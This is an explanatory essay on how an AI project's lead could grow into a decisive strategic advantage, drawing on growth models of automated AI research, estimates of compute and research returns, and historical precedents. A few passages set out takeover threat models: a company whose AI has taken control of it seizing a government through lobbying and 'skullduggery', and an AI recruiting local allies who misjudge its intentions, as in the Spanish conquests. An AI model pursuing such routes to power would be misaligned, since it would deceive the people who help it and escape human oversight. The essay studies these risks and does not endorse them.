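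The size of a capability lead depends on how one measures capability, even when both projects' resources are known exactly. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a frontier developer that spends exponentially more on compute every year with a small developer whose spending stays the same. Both benefit from better hardware and algorithms, so the small developer's effective compute grows too. Suppose it grows tenfold a year while the frontier developer's grows a hundredfold. The small developer then takes six years to get as far as the frontier developer gets in three, and ten years to get as far as it gets in five, so the delay grows from three years to five and keeps growing.

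On any test with a maximum score, the gap between the two projects eventually shrinks to nothing, because neither can exceed the maximum. On a scale that rises by one point with every tenfold increase in compute, the gap grows by a point every year. Fogelson and colleagues prove that if a scale has no maximum and grows regularly, the gap closes only if the score rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which itself grows extremely slowly.

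They give the example of two programmers who use AI. One wants short tasks done correctly and will eventually notice little difference between developers' systems. The other wants the system to complete ever longer tasks and will always prefer the frontier one. A military contest could resemble either case. A small difference in missile defence can matter a lot, since a system that stops 99 percent of missiles lets through ten times as many as one that stops 99.9 percent.

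### How much progress is private

The private share matters a great deal in this argument, but it is hard to measure. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to measure it in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, using 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and estimated how much of the difference came from training compute, how much from progress shared across the field and how much from each company's own methods.

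The companies' own methods explain an estimated 14 to 18 percent of the differences in scores. Over the period, shared progress reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5. For the best models, though, compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance. GPT-4.5, the top model at the end of the period, used roughly 5,000 times as much compute as the top model at the start, which alone would account for the whole improvement. Company methods made more difference to small, cheap models, where other developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as the most efficient ones for the same result.

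These estimates probably miss some secret methods. Mertens and colleagues assume that each company's advantage stayed constant over the whole period, so a method that put one company ahead for six months before others copied it would mostly not count toward that company's advantage. They also leave out reasoning models, which use extra compute to work through a problem before answering. For several large models, they rely on outside estimates of training compute.

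Compute doesn't fit neatly into Kokotajlo's toy model. A company's chips are private because its rivals can't use them, but a rival with enough money can buy similar ones, and better chips help everyone who buys them. If compute drives most progress at the frontier, holding a lead depends less on secrets than it does in the toy model and more on being able to keep buying chips.

In Gan's model, the follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader's discoveries, which closes about 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month. At the start, this learning provides 81 percent of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower catches up in 12 months. It would take a little under eight at its initial speed, but it slows down because it has less left to learn as it gets closer. Setting the learning to zero in Gan's equation raises the catch-up time to about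 20 months, so perfect secrecy would be worth roughly eight months to a leader that had stopped. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the rate of learning to fit them, so none of these figures is a measurement.

The private share could rise if AI takes over the research. On the view that Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine, the pace of progress would then depend only on how good the best available AI systems are at research. A project that kept such systems to itself would get little from public discoveries. But this alone wouldn't lengthen its time lead. If two projects automate their research in the same way, the gap between their capabilities grows while the time between them stays the same. To lengthen its time lead, the frontrunner would need some further advantage, such as more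 compute.

Kokotajlo guessed, without giving a calculation, that even in a takeoff lasting several years, having 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start would probably be enough for one corporation to gain a decisive strategic advantage. In the example with a hoard of 30 ideas, a private share of 30 percent is enough within a year if progress is 100 times as fast as before, but takes nine years if progress is only ten times as fast.

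### Selling, leaking and hiring

Kokotajlo also listed other forces that could change the length of a lead. Some could lengthen it. People want to work for the leading project and invest in it. Its product may attract more users, whose data make the product better. Big companies with a technological lead also often lobby for regulations that make it harder for competitors to enter the market. Spies, hackers, leaks, staff who leave for a rival, and income lost by not selling discoveries could shorten a lead. Taking all these into account, he thought the forces that lengthen a lead would have to be very strong to overcome the effect of a general speed-up.

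Kokotajlo's dispute with Christiano was largely about sales. Christiano argued that projects routinely pay to use one another's private discoveries. He said a project that sells nothing has less money for compute and other people's technology, so it falls behind even if its own ideas are better. Kokotajlo replied that AI companies often go for years without making a profit, citing DeepMind, which was then losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year.

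Kokotajlo came to accept that this reply works less well in a takeoff than in an ordinary economy. If world output grows tenfold in three years, an investor whose wealth stays the same ends up with a tenth of their former share. People who could afford the leading project in the first year could no longer afford it in the fourth. Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, suggested a way around this. A company can sell the use of its AI without revealing how it works, much as Google earns money from its search engine without publishing its methods. This weakens Christiano's objection considerably, because the company earns income while keeping most of its secrets. But its competitors can still use the product and may learn something from it.

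On leaks, Kokotajlo expected a takeoff to favour the frontrunner. Technology might progress 10 to 100 times faster, but he didn't expect spies and disloyal employees to speed up as much, since they would still be people in human institutions. Suppose a private idea stays secret for two years on average. A project that finds 5 private ideas a year has about 10 secrets at any time. If it starts to find 50 a year and each still stays secret for two years, it will have about 100. If the general pace has also risen tenfold, those 100 secrets give the same lead in time as the 10 did before.

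Slow leaks can therefore preserve a time lead, provided the project's private research speeds up as much as everyone else's. They don't help if a spy copies all the project's secrets at once. Kokotajlo was unsure whether slow leaks would offset the effect he had overlooked. He predicted only that a decisive strategic advantage was probably more likely in an AI takeoff than in the past.

Followers might also share their discoveries with each other but not with the frontrunner. Kokotajlo thought such a coalition would be hard to form and harder to keep free of leaks, because AI progress comes mainly from a few unusually able people talking face to face. Even a successful coalition would amount to another project that could itself gain a decisive advantage. Christiano instead thought that progress depended more on compute, energy, data and other software than on individual insights. The findings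 of Mertens and colleagues support him on compute, at least for the models they studied.

### Companies and major powers

Christiano conceded part of Kokotajlo's conclusion. He agreed that "it wouldn't be crazy" for a major world power to pull ahead of the others technologically and eventually win a war easily. He also expected this to happen over shorter and shorter periods if technological and economic progress accelerated. But he still doubted that a company could do it. To have more compute than everyone else combined, a project would already need a large fraction of the world's spending, and he thought it would then be more like a coalition of states than a company.

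Governments can also avoid the problem with sales. Kokotajlo pointed out that a state could tax an economy growing quickly thanks to public AI technology and spend the money on a secret project. The project would have all the public ideas as well as its own, and its budget would grow with the economy even if it never sold anything.

The 30-year figure also fits states better than companies, because Kokotajlo derived it from the strongest states in history. One commenter pointed out that the lead a project needs depends on its starting size. A billion-dollar project would have to grow tens of thousands of times larger to match the rest of the world, whereas a country with an eighth of world output would have to grow only sevenfold. The same time lead is therefore worth much less to a company that has to win with its own resources.

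Kokotajlo imagined a company taking over the United States government through lobbying and activism rather than fighting it, with the help of advanced technology and "maybe some skullduggery". He usually also imagined that the company's own AI systems had already taken control of the company. Such a company would need a lead in persuasion and political strategy, and its lead in AI research would help only if its AI was also good at those things.

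## Growth models: when a small lead becomes a large gap

Kokotajlo's two cars stayed three seconds apart while the distance between them kept growing. Two AI projects can move apart in the same way, and how far depends on how sharply both accelerate. They could accelerate very sharply if AI did the research that improves AI. Economists and AI researchers study this with simple growth equations.

### The feedback loop and its equation

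In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which better AI systems enlarge the research workforce by doing more of the work and doing it faster. The larger workforce then builds still better systems. They focus on software because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips require factories that take years to build. Forethought had argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that this feedback could outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

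AI companies already use AI for much of their programming, but the growth models mostly concern the point at which AI can do all the research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could then run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. Leading companies now employ thousands. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) that OpenAI can generate in a day by the roughly 500,000 tokens that an AI model used on research tasks lasting up to eight hours, and allow for a tenfold error either way.

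To turn the feedback into an equation, let A stand for the quality of AI software, measured by how much research a given set of chips can do when running it. Economists often use a formula by Charles Jones for the way research improves technology:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The left side is the rate at which A rises, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and if it is lower, the rate less than doubles because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as A rises.

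Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains what happens when AI supplies all the labour. The amount of labour is then the number of chips, C, times the quality of the software, so L = C × A. Jones's formula becomes

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If the number of chips stays fixed, everything in front of A is a constant. With k for that constant and p for the power 1 + λ − β, the equation is

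dA/dt = k × A^p

The power p determines how A grows. At p = 0, A rises by the same amount every year. Between 0 and 1, it grows faster than that but more slowly than an exponential. At 1, growth is exponential, so A always takes the same time to double. Above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and A follows a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a definite date. p is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β, meaning that extra labour speeds up progress more than the growing difficulty of new ideas slows it down.

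Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes capability would actually become infinite. People who use these models usually think the curve could fit well for a while, perhaps over a very large range of capability, before some limit applies.

### Two projects on the same curve

Suppose k is 1, the frontrunner has a capability of 1 at time 0, and a follower repeats the frontrunner's path 0.1 time units later. Under exponential growth, the frontrunner's capability is e^t, which is always e^0.1, or about 1.1, times the follower's. Under hyperbolic growth with p = 2, the frontrunner's capability is 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at time 1. The follower's is 1/(1.1 − t), so the ratio of the frontrunner's capability to the follower's is (1.1 − t)/(1 − t).

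| Time | Ratio under linear growth (p = 0) | Ratio under exponential growth (p = 1) | Frontrunner's capability under hyperbolic growth (p = 2) | Follower's capability under hyperbolic growth | Ratio under hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1 | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 1.06 | 1.11 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 1.05 | 1.11 | 100 | 9.1 | 11 |

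The time lead is 0.1 throughout. The follower is now where the frontrunner was 0.1 time units ago, so the ratio of their capabilities is always the factor by which the frontrunner has improved since then. Likewise, the size of the capability gap produced by a six-month lead depends only on how much the frontrunner improves in six months.

If one time unit is five years, the lead is six months, and the last row is 18 days before the equation reaches infinity. Nearly all of the gap opens in the final months. At the halfway point, after two and a half years, the frontrunner's advantage has grown only from 10 percent to 20 percent.

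Growth has to stop somewhere, and the capability level at which it stops determines the largest gap. If capability cannot exceed 10, the frontrunner is never more than twice as capable as the follower. With a limit of 100, the ratio peaks at 11, and with a limit of 1,000, it peaks at 101. The gap closes when the follower reaches the same limit 0.1 time units later. In the five-year example, the frontrunner would have at most six months to use its largest advantage. Ord suggests several reasons why growth might stop well short of the best possible intelligence, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data.

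Because A measures efficiency here, a ratio of 11 means only that the frontrunner can run 11 times as much AI labour on the same chips. Each AI researcher is no more intelligent. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and notes that it omits the increase in intelligence that gives the intelligence explosion its name. He considers it something of a lower bound, since the AI could also work on making itself more intelligent whenever that was the better option.

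### Explosive growth that never reaches infinity

In the equation with a power of A, growth is either at most exponential or reaches infinity at a definite date. Ord's main point is that this restriction comes from the choice of equation, and that growth can stay faster than exponential forever without reaching infinity. One example is dA/dt = A × log A, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. This could happen if AI researchers learned from one another, so that each became slightly more productive as their number grew.

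This would be a rare case if progress were perfectly smooth. But an AI system has to finish designing and training its successor before the successor can start work, so Ord replaces the smooth curve with a series of steps. He calls the time each step takes the generation time. If capability starts at 1 and each generation adds A² to the capability A of the one before, the sequence is 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, and so on. If a generation takes one time unit, capability has only reached 2 at time 1, when the smooth version with the same exponent becomes infinite.

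The sequence grows extremely fast, but it is finite at every date because only a limited number of generations fit in before then, and each adds a finite amount. Capability can become infinite by some date only if infinitely many generations fit in before it, so generation times have to shrink towards zero quickly enough that their total is finite. In an example Ord takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers repeatedly double the speed of the computers they run on. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next half a year, and so on, so infinitely many doublings take four years in total. If the generations instead took 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time would grow without limit, and capability would never become infinite.

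If generation time shrinks quickly enough, a small, constant improvement in each generation is sufficient. Otherwise, no improvement is large enough, however fast the gains grow from one generation to the next.

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent can rewrite the tools and instructions around its own model in seconds, but it would soon run out of useful changes if the model stayed the same. Improving the main training process takes months, and designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. He therefore thinks growth might go through several phases. It would start at the exponential rate of human research and speed up as AI shortened the generations. Once the generations could get no shorter, growth would become exponential again at a much faster rate, and finally level off.

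Whether capability reaches infinity in finite time is important mathematically but hardly affects the competition between projects. If capability grows with each generation in the sequence 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, a frontrunner one generation ahead is first 2 times as capable as its follower, then 3, 7 and 43 times. The gap grows even though the generations never get shorter.

Another of Ord's examples is an AI whose capability grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, 30 percent in the next, and so on. This looks like the start of a hyperbola, but if the pattern continues, capability grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and never reaches infinity. On that curve, a project with a six-month lead is about 6 times as capable as its follower when the leader reaches month 6, and about 220 times as capable when the leader reaches month 12.

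Generation time also determines how many generations fit into a lead. Suppose every generation is twice as capable as the last:

| Generation time | Generations in a six-month lead | Frontrunner's capability relative to the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1 | 2 times |
| Three months | 2 | 4 times |
| One month | 6 | 64 times |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's objection about a rival one level behind is therefore strong if each generation takes six months and much weaker if each takes one month.

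If generation time falls from six months to one month and stays there, the gap widens from 2-fold to 64-fold and then holds steady. It shrinks when capability levels off. Ord thinks that AI doing AI research would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

### Estimates of how strong the feedback is

Economists usually measure the strength of the feedback by the returns to research effort, λ/β. Returns of 2 mean that software quality doubles twice each time the total research done so far doubles. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, the growth rate of software quality rises when returns are above 1, stays constant when they equal 1, and falls when they are below 1.

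Chan and colleagues write r for the returns to research effort, while Ord writes r for the power called p here. Both pass 1 when λ equals β, but they are otherwise different numbers. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, the returns to research effort are 2 and the power is 1.3. Someone who confused the two would misjudge how sharply growth accelerates.

Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data from three areas of AI research and found central values between 1.2 and 1.9. These estimates are very uncertain. Their 90 percent intervals are about 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last, for language models, lies entirely above 1.

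Chan and colleagues illustrate such returns by averaging the estimates, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by about 31 percent, so each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace. Nine doublings then take about 17 months, after which progress is more than ten times as fast as now.

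On the same figures, a six-month lead at today's pace makes the frontrunner's software about 2.5 times as good as the follower's. If the follower fully automates its research six months after the frontrunner and repeats the frontrunner's path, that ratio grows to about 50 by the time the frontrunner's progress is ten times as fast as now. The ratio would stay at 2.5 if returns were exactly 1 and would shrink if they were lower.

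These results depend on λ and the starting pace of progress as well as the returns. In the usual version of Jones's model, λ cannot exceed 1, since a value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. If λ is set to 1 and the returns stay the same, β is about 0.72 and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. However, the assumed starting pace could be too slow, since millions of new AI researchers might speed up progress from the first day.

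Chan and colleagues explain why the true returns could be lower or higher than estimated. The historical data come from years when compute was growing rapidly, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from chips. That would make the estimates too high for a future with a fixed number of chips. The estimates could also be too low, because most leave out improvements made after a model's main training and ignore the possibility that one brilliant researcher can do what any number of mediocre ones cannot. Ho and Whitfill also measured labour by the number of people publishing papers in a field, which misses ideas borrowed from neighbouring fields. And economists have tested such models on growth of a few percent a year, far slower than in an intelligence explosion.

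Ord shows that without strong assumptions about the growth equation, nobody can tell from returns over a limited period whether growth will go to infinity. The survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) likewise warns that gains over a few generations don't necessarily mean that acceleration will continue. But a limited period may be all that matters for competing projects, because the 50-fold gap in Chan and colleagues' example requires only nine doublings.

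### Compute and data

Two researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined what might stop the acceleration, including shortages of compute, data and experiments (METR, 2026). They found no overwhelming evidence for any of these, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The relationship they were least sure of was how much faster algorithms improve when the models doing the research get better.

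Researchers test new algorithms by training models, which takes chips as well as labour. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to see how well labour can replace compute in AI research. Two versions of their model gave opposite answers. In one, labour can replace compute well enough for an intelligence explosion on a fixed number of chips. In the other, useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and such an explosion is impossible. More efficient algorithms don't solve this problem, because they reduce the compute needed for the experiments and for the largest training runs by the same proportion.

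In a guest post for the research group Epoch AI, Henry Josephson reported that the algorithms that most improve large models also take the most compute to find and test. But Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small training runs, and AI researchers might learn to do this better.

A shortage of compute can also slow progress without stopping it. Suppose doubling labour alone raises research input by only about a quarter, while doubling both labour and compute doubles it. Ho and Whitfill's range of 1.2 to 1.9 would then shrink to about 0.4 to 0.6, and progress would gradually slow after full automation.

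In a stricter version, no amount of labour can push progress beyond a maximum speed. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses a standard economic formula in which a parameter, ρ, measures how well labour and compute can replace each other. At ρ = −0.2, unlimited superintelligent AI researchers working with today's chips would speed up software progress about 30-fold. If labour and compute have equal weight at the start, the maximum speed-up is 2^(−1/ρ), which is 32-fold at −0.2, about 1,000-fold at −0.1 and 2-fold at −1. A modest change in ρ, which nobody has measured well, can therefore change the maximum greatly.

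A limit of this kind would let the gap between projects widen and then narrow. When progress is 30 times faster than today, a six-month lead equals 15 years of progress at today's pace. But once extra labour stops helping, only the growing difficulty of new ideas affects growth, and the power p falls to 1 − β. With Chan and colleagues' value for β, that is almost exactly zero, so growth becomes linear and the ratio between the projects drifts back towards 1. A shortage of compute can also change the time lead itself. If experiments limit both projects, a follower with twice as many chips can overtake the frontrunner, even with somewhat worse AI researchers.

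Data would limit some abilities much more than others. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers now get around this by having models attempt problems and learn from whether the answers are right. An AI can likewise test changes to its own code. In biology, it may have to wait for slow, expensive real-world results, and some tasks have no clear way to tell a good answer from a bad one. A frontrunner might therefore gain a very large lead in programming and other work that a computer can check, but stay only slightly ahead in everything else.

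### Work that AI cannot yet do

Most of the calculations above assume that AI does all the research. If a few necessary tasks still require people, those people can delay the rest of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the period before full automation by separating progress in capability from progress in efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute.

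An intelligence explosion requires both the efficiency and the capability of AI to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks faster and faster, but progress is limited by how fast people do the rest. If only capability improves, a fixed AI workforce is spread over more and more tasks.

Tadepalli calculates returns separately for efficiency and capability, and both have to be above 1. For efficiency, AI's output per unit of compute has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year, while the number of researchers has grown about 2.4-fold, which gives returns of 1.07. The capability calculation starts with the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes a little under half of the growth to software. Each doubling lets AI take over an estimated 60 percent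 of the remaining human work. The resulting returns are 3.45.

Both central estimates are above 1, but the one for efficiency is only just above it. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible values, and 49 percent of them produced an intelligence explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as a probability, since the data are noisy and come from past rather than current AI development. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training. If that compute is a serious constraint, an explosion is less likely than in these simulations.

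In this model, the tasks still done by humans set a maximum on research capacity, and that maximum rises steeply as AI takes over the last of them. With Tadepalli's central values, capacity can be at most about 6 times that of the human researchers alone when AI does half of the tasks. The maximum is about 60 times at 80 percent and about 370 times at 90 percent. If the frontrunner has automated 90 percent of its research and the follower 80 percent, the frontrunner's maximum is about six times the follower's, though it benefits fully only if it has enough chips to run the AI researchers.

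This makes the last stage of automation especially important for a lead. While people still do much of the work, both projects progress at roughly human speed, and a lead of a few months matters little. The frontrunner escapes that constraint first and can widen its lead while the follower is still limited by the speed of its human staff. If some tasks are never automated, both projects eventually slow down and the follower narrows the gap.

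### Waiting for training runs and physical tests

Some steps take time no matter how much labour a project has. The largest training runs can last three months or more. If every new generation needs one, a project can train at most two generations during a six-month lead. Chan and colleagues mention that projects could get round this delay by continuing to improve the same model after its main training, or by finding methods that reach the same ability with less training. They found no direct evidence on how much the delay would slow progress. Long training runs limit how many generations fit into a lead but not how much each one improves, so a frontrunner with months of extra AI research behind its next model could still move far ahead in a single release.

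Physical tests may delay AI's use in other technologies for longer. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents that develop a technology by testing one idea after another. More intelligent agents are better at choosing which idea to test, but every test takes the same time. Even an agent that always chose the best available idea needed 902 time units to finish when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 when each test took one unit.

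The benefit of intelligence also has a limit in this model. Suppose one agent deliberately picks a good idea 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent of the time, and both otherwise choose at random. If nearly all ideas are bad, the better agent progresses about nine times as fast. If half of them are good, the weaker agent often succeeds by luck, and the better one is only about 1.7 times as fast. An agent that picked a good idea every time was only 2 to 12 percent faster than the 90 percent agent.

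The limit follows partly from how Luuk defines intelligence, since no agent can choose well more than 100 percent of the time. A real AI might also design experiments that answer several questions at once, or replace some experiments with simulations. A project with many laboratories could run tests side by side. But the result still matters for two advanced projects, because both might already choose experiments well. The frontrunner's AI could then be far more capable than the follower's without developing new materials or weapons much faster. In such fields, a six-month lead may give a project little more than six extra months of test results. Luuk accepts that testing time is much less of an obstacle in purely digital work, where AI can run tests at computer speed, although the limit on the benefit of intelligence applies there too.

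## Historical evidence on sudden advances and technological leads

Growth equations can show how a small lead might become a large one, but nobody has yet observed an AI takeoff. Researchers have therefore studied older technologies to see how often progress comes in jumps and how much a technological lead helped those who had it.

### How often technology jumps

The broadest search for jumps in technological progress is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group extended over the next five years. It covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, such as the height of buildings, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the power of explosives. The researchers measured each jump by the number of years it put a technology ahead of its earlier trend. For example, if a measure that had been rising by 2 units a year rose from 600 to 800 in five years, the jump would be 95 years,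 because a gain of 200 units would normally have taken 100 years.

They counted every jump of at least ten years and called those of at least 100 years large. Twenty of the 38 trends contained a jump, and 15 contained a large one. Many old records are so sparse or noisy that an apparent jump may mean little, so the researchers also judged whether each one clearly broke with the earlier trend. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and clear. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes them:

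| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
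| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
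| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

Several of these jumps made little practical difference. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and lost money for years. The first telegraph cable worked for about a month, and a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Jumps were much more common in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship (4.6 per trend), than in all the other trends (0.7 per trend). Even nuclear weapons, which released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as earlier explosives, were not clearly a cheaper way to blow things up. This evidence makes a sudden advance in one AI ability easier to imagine than a sudden advance in the overall value of AI.

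Some of the jumps came from steady progress that reached a threshold. Aeroplanes got faster every year after 1903, but they could not compete with ships across the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By then they were about four times as fast as the best liners. Missiles are a more extreme case, because a ballistic missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the ocean. Grace points out that anyone following the progress of rockets could have predicted this jump. Yudkowsky argues that some AI abilities are of little use until they are complete, and these cases are precedents for that pattern. But they also suggest that people who track the right measure may get some warning.

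The likelihood of a jump depends on whether it is measured per year or per unit of progress. In an average year, a trend had about a 0.1 percent chance of a large, clear jump, but such jumps accounted for about 14 percent of all progress in an average trend. The second figure is more relevant to a takeoff, because a takeoff would involve a lot of progress in a short time. If the decisive capability were at a random point along one of these trends, there would be about a one in seven chance of reaching it in a large jump. AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the figure for technology in general is probably lower.

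Measuring jumps in years of progress at the previous rate makes them harder to detect in fast-moving fields. Explosives had improved only about fourfold in the thousand years before 1945, so even a modest improvement would have put them centuries ahead of the trend. If an AI capability doubles every six months, a ten-year jump means a millionfold improvement. A 16-fold improvement would be only two years ahead of the trend, too little for AI Impacts to count, but it might be enough for one project to overtake another.

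The two AI trends in the collection, chess programs and image recognition, contained no jump of ten years or more. AlexNet, the neural network that made a famous advance in image recognition in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. Grace notes that two trends aren't many. She also found that 15 of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a jump. If that relationship is real, a sudden advance in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, but she describes it as a quick observation that needs checking.

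### Has world output ever sped up this suddenly?

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applies Christiano's economic test to the past. He compares a four-year doubling of output with a one-year doubling, but the same four-to-one ratio can be applied to growth at any speed. For example, if output doubles in 100 years, the test is whether it had already doubled in 400 years or less.

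The researchers found two apparent exceptions. Output doubled in the 6,000 years from 10,000 to 4000 BC, though it had probably never before doubled in as few as 24,000. It doubled again in the 1,000 years from 4000 to 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000. Every later acceleration, including the Industrial Revolution, followed a doubling that took at most four times as long. Output also doubled in the 300 years after 1300 without having doubled in the 1,200 years before, but it had doubled within 1,200 years at an earlier time.

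The ancient figures are very weak. They come mostly from estimates by the economist J. Bradford DeLong, which AI Impacts took from Wikipedia, and the earliest are thousands of years apart. AI Impacts had to extrapolate the first exception from one 15,000-year interval, in which output grew at a pace that would double it in about 45,000 years. The second exception depends on when growth happened between 10,000 and 4000 BC. If nearly all of it came after 8000 BC, output doubled within 4,000 years and the exception disappears. AI Impacts also marks the spreadsheet behind the comparison as temporarily wrong.

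Both exceptions fall in the period after people began farming, around 9000 BC. If farming and industry are the closest precedents for AI, one may have failed Christiano's test and the other passed it, but two cases are far too few to estimate odds. The test also compares growth only with earlier growth. The spread of farming may have been sudden by that standard, but it still took thousands of years, so it doesn't show whether governments could react to a change that takes months.

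### The Spanish conquests

A sudden advance matters to rivals only if the leader can use it. A participant in Katja Grace's reading group proposed the sixteenth-century Spanish conquests as an example of a decisive strategic advantage. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, and Francisco Pizarro had 168 when he captured the Inca emperor in Peru. Each brought down an empire of millions, and the participant thought two such victories could hardly be a fluke.

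In Oxford University Press's *Native conquistadors* (2021), the archaeologist David Carballo calls the story of 500 Spaniards toppling the Aztecs a myth. Tlaxcala, a state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades, gave Cortés tens of thousands of experienced warriors, as well as food, shelter and knowledge of the country. Carballo thinks the conquest would have been impossible without such allies. In the summer of 1520 the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of the capital and killed hundreds of them. Cortés retreated to Tlaxcala, and a largely native army took the city the next year.

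Disease also helped the Spaniards. In *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico*, Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues (2002) estimate that the smallpox epidemic of 1519 to 1520 killed 5 to 8 million people. According to *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention*, that was between a fifth and a third of the population, and the Spaniards had immunity while most of their opponents did not. The epidemic killed the Aztec ruler Cuitláhuac and many of his soldiers. Smallpox reached the Inca Empire before Pizarro did, and he arrived at the end of a civil war between two brothers over the throne.

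Even after the epidemic, Mexico had perhaps 17 to 20 million people, so disease alone cannot explain how so few Spaniards won. Kokotajlo accepted that the Spaniards had local help, but replied in the reading group that an AI would have it too. The conquests support him on this point, because Cortés could use one part of the population against another and never had to outproduce or outnumber the Aztecs with his own people. Christiano's estimate that a small project would need a 10,000-fold gain in productivity leaves out this route to power.

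Carballo also explains why Spain's allies agreed to help. In central Mexico, a victorious city usually taxed the cities it defeated and otherwise left them to govern themselves. The Tlaxcalans therefore did not expect the direct rule that Spain later imposed, and they spent the rest of the century petitioning for partial autonomy. People who help an AI project defeat their rivals could misjudge its intentions in the same way.

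When Cortés and Pizarro arrived, the Aztecs and Incas had no experience of Europeans or their weapons, and they had no horses or steel of their own. An AI frontrunner would face governments that know what AI is and followers with their own systems, perhaps only a few months behind. The Spaniards also conquered two regions rather than the world, and Spain remained one of several European powers. People remember Cortés and Pizarro because they won, so estimating how often a small, better-equipped force defeats a large state would require counting the expeditions that failed as well.

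### Britain's industrial lead

Britain is a better test of a long lead in general technology. It industrialised decades before its rivals, and its empire eventually covered about a quarter of the world's land. Yet it never came close to ruling the other great powers. It lost its American colonies early in the Industrial Revolution and needed allies to defeat Napoleon. By the First World War, the United States and Germany had overtaken it in manufacturing.

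Britain's industrial lead only partly explains its empire. The East India Company won control of Bengal at the Battle of Plassey in 1757, before industrialisation had gone far, and it won largely because the commander of the opposing army had agreed to change sides. Like the conquest of Mexico, this shows that a small organisation can take over a large state from within. It also fits poorly with Christiano's view that only a major power could turn a technological lead into conquest, since the winner was a company, though one with a royal charter and its own army.

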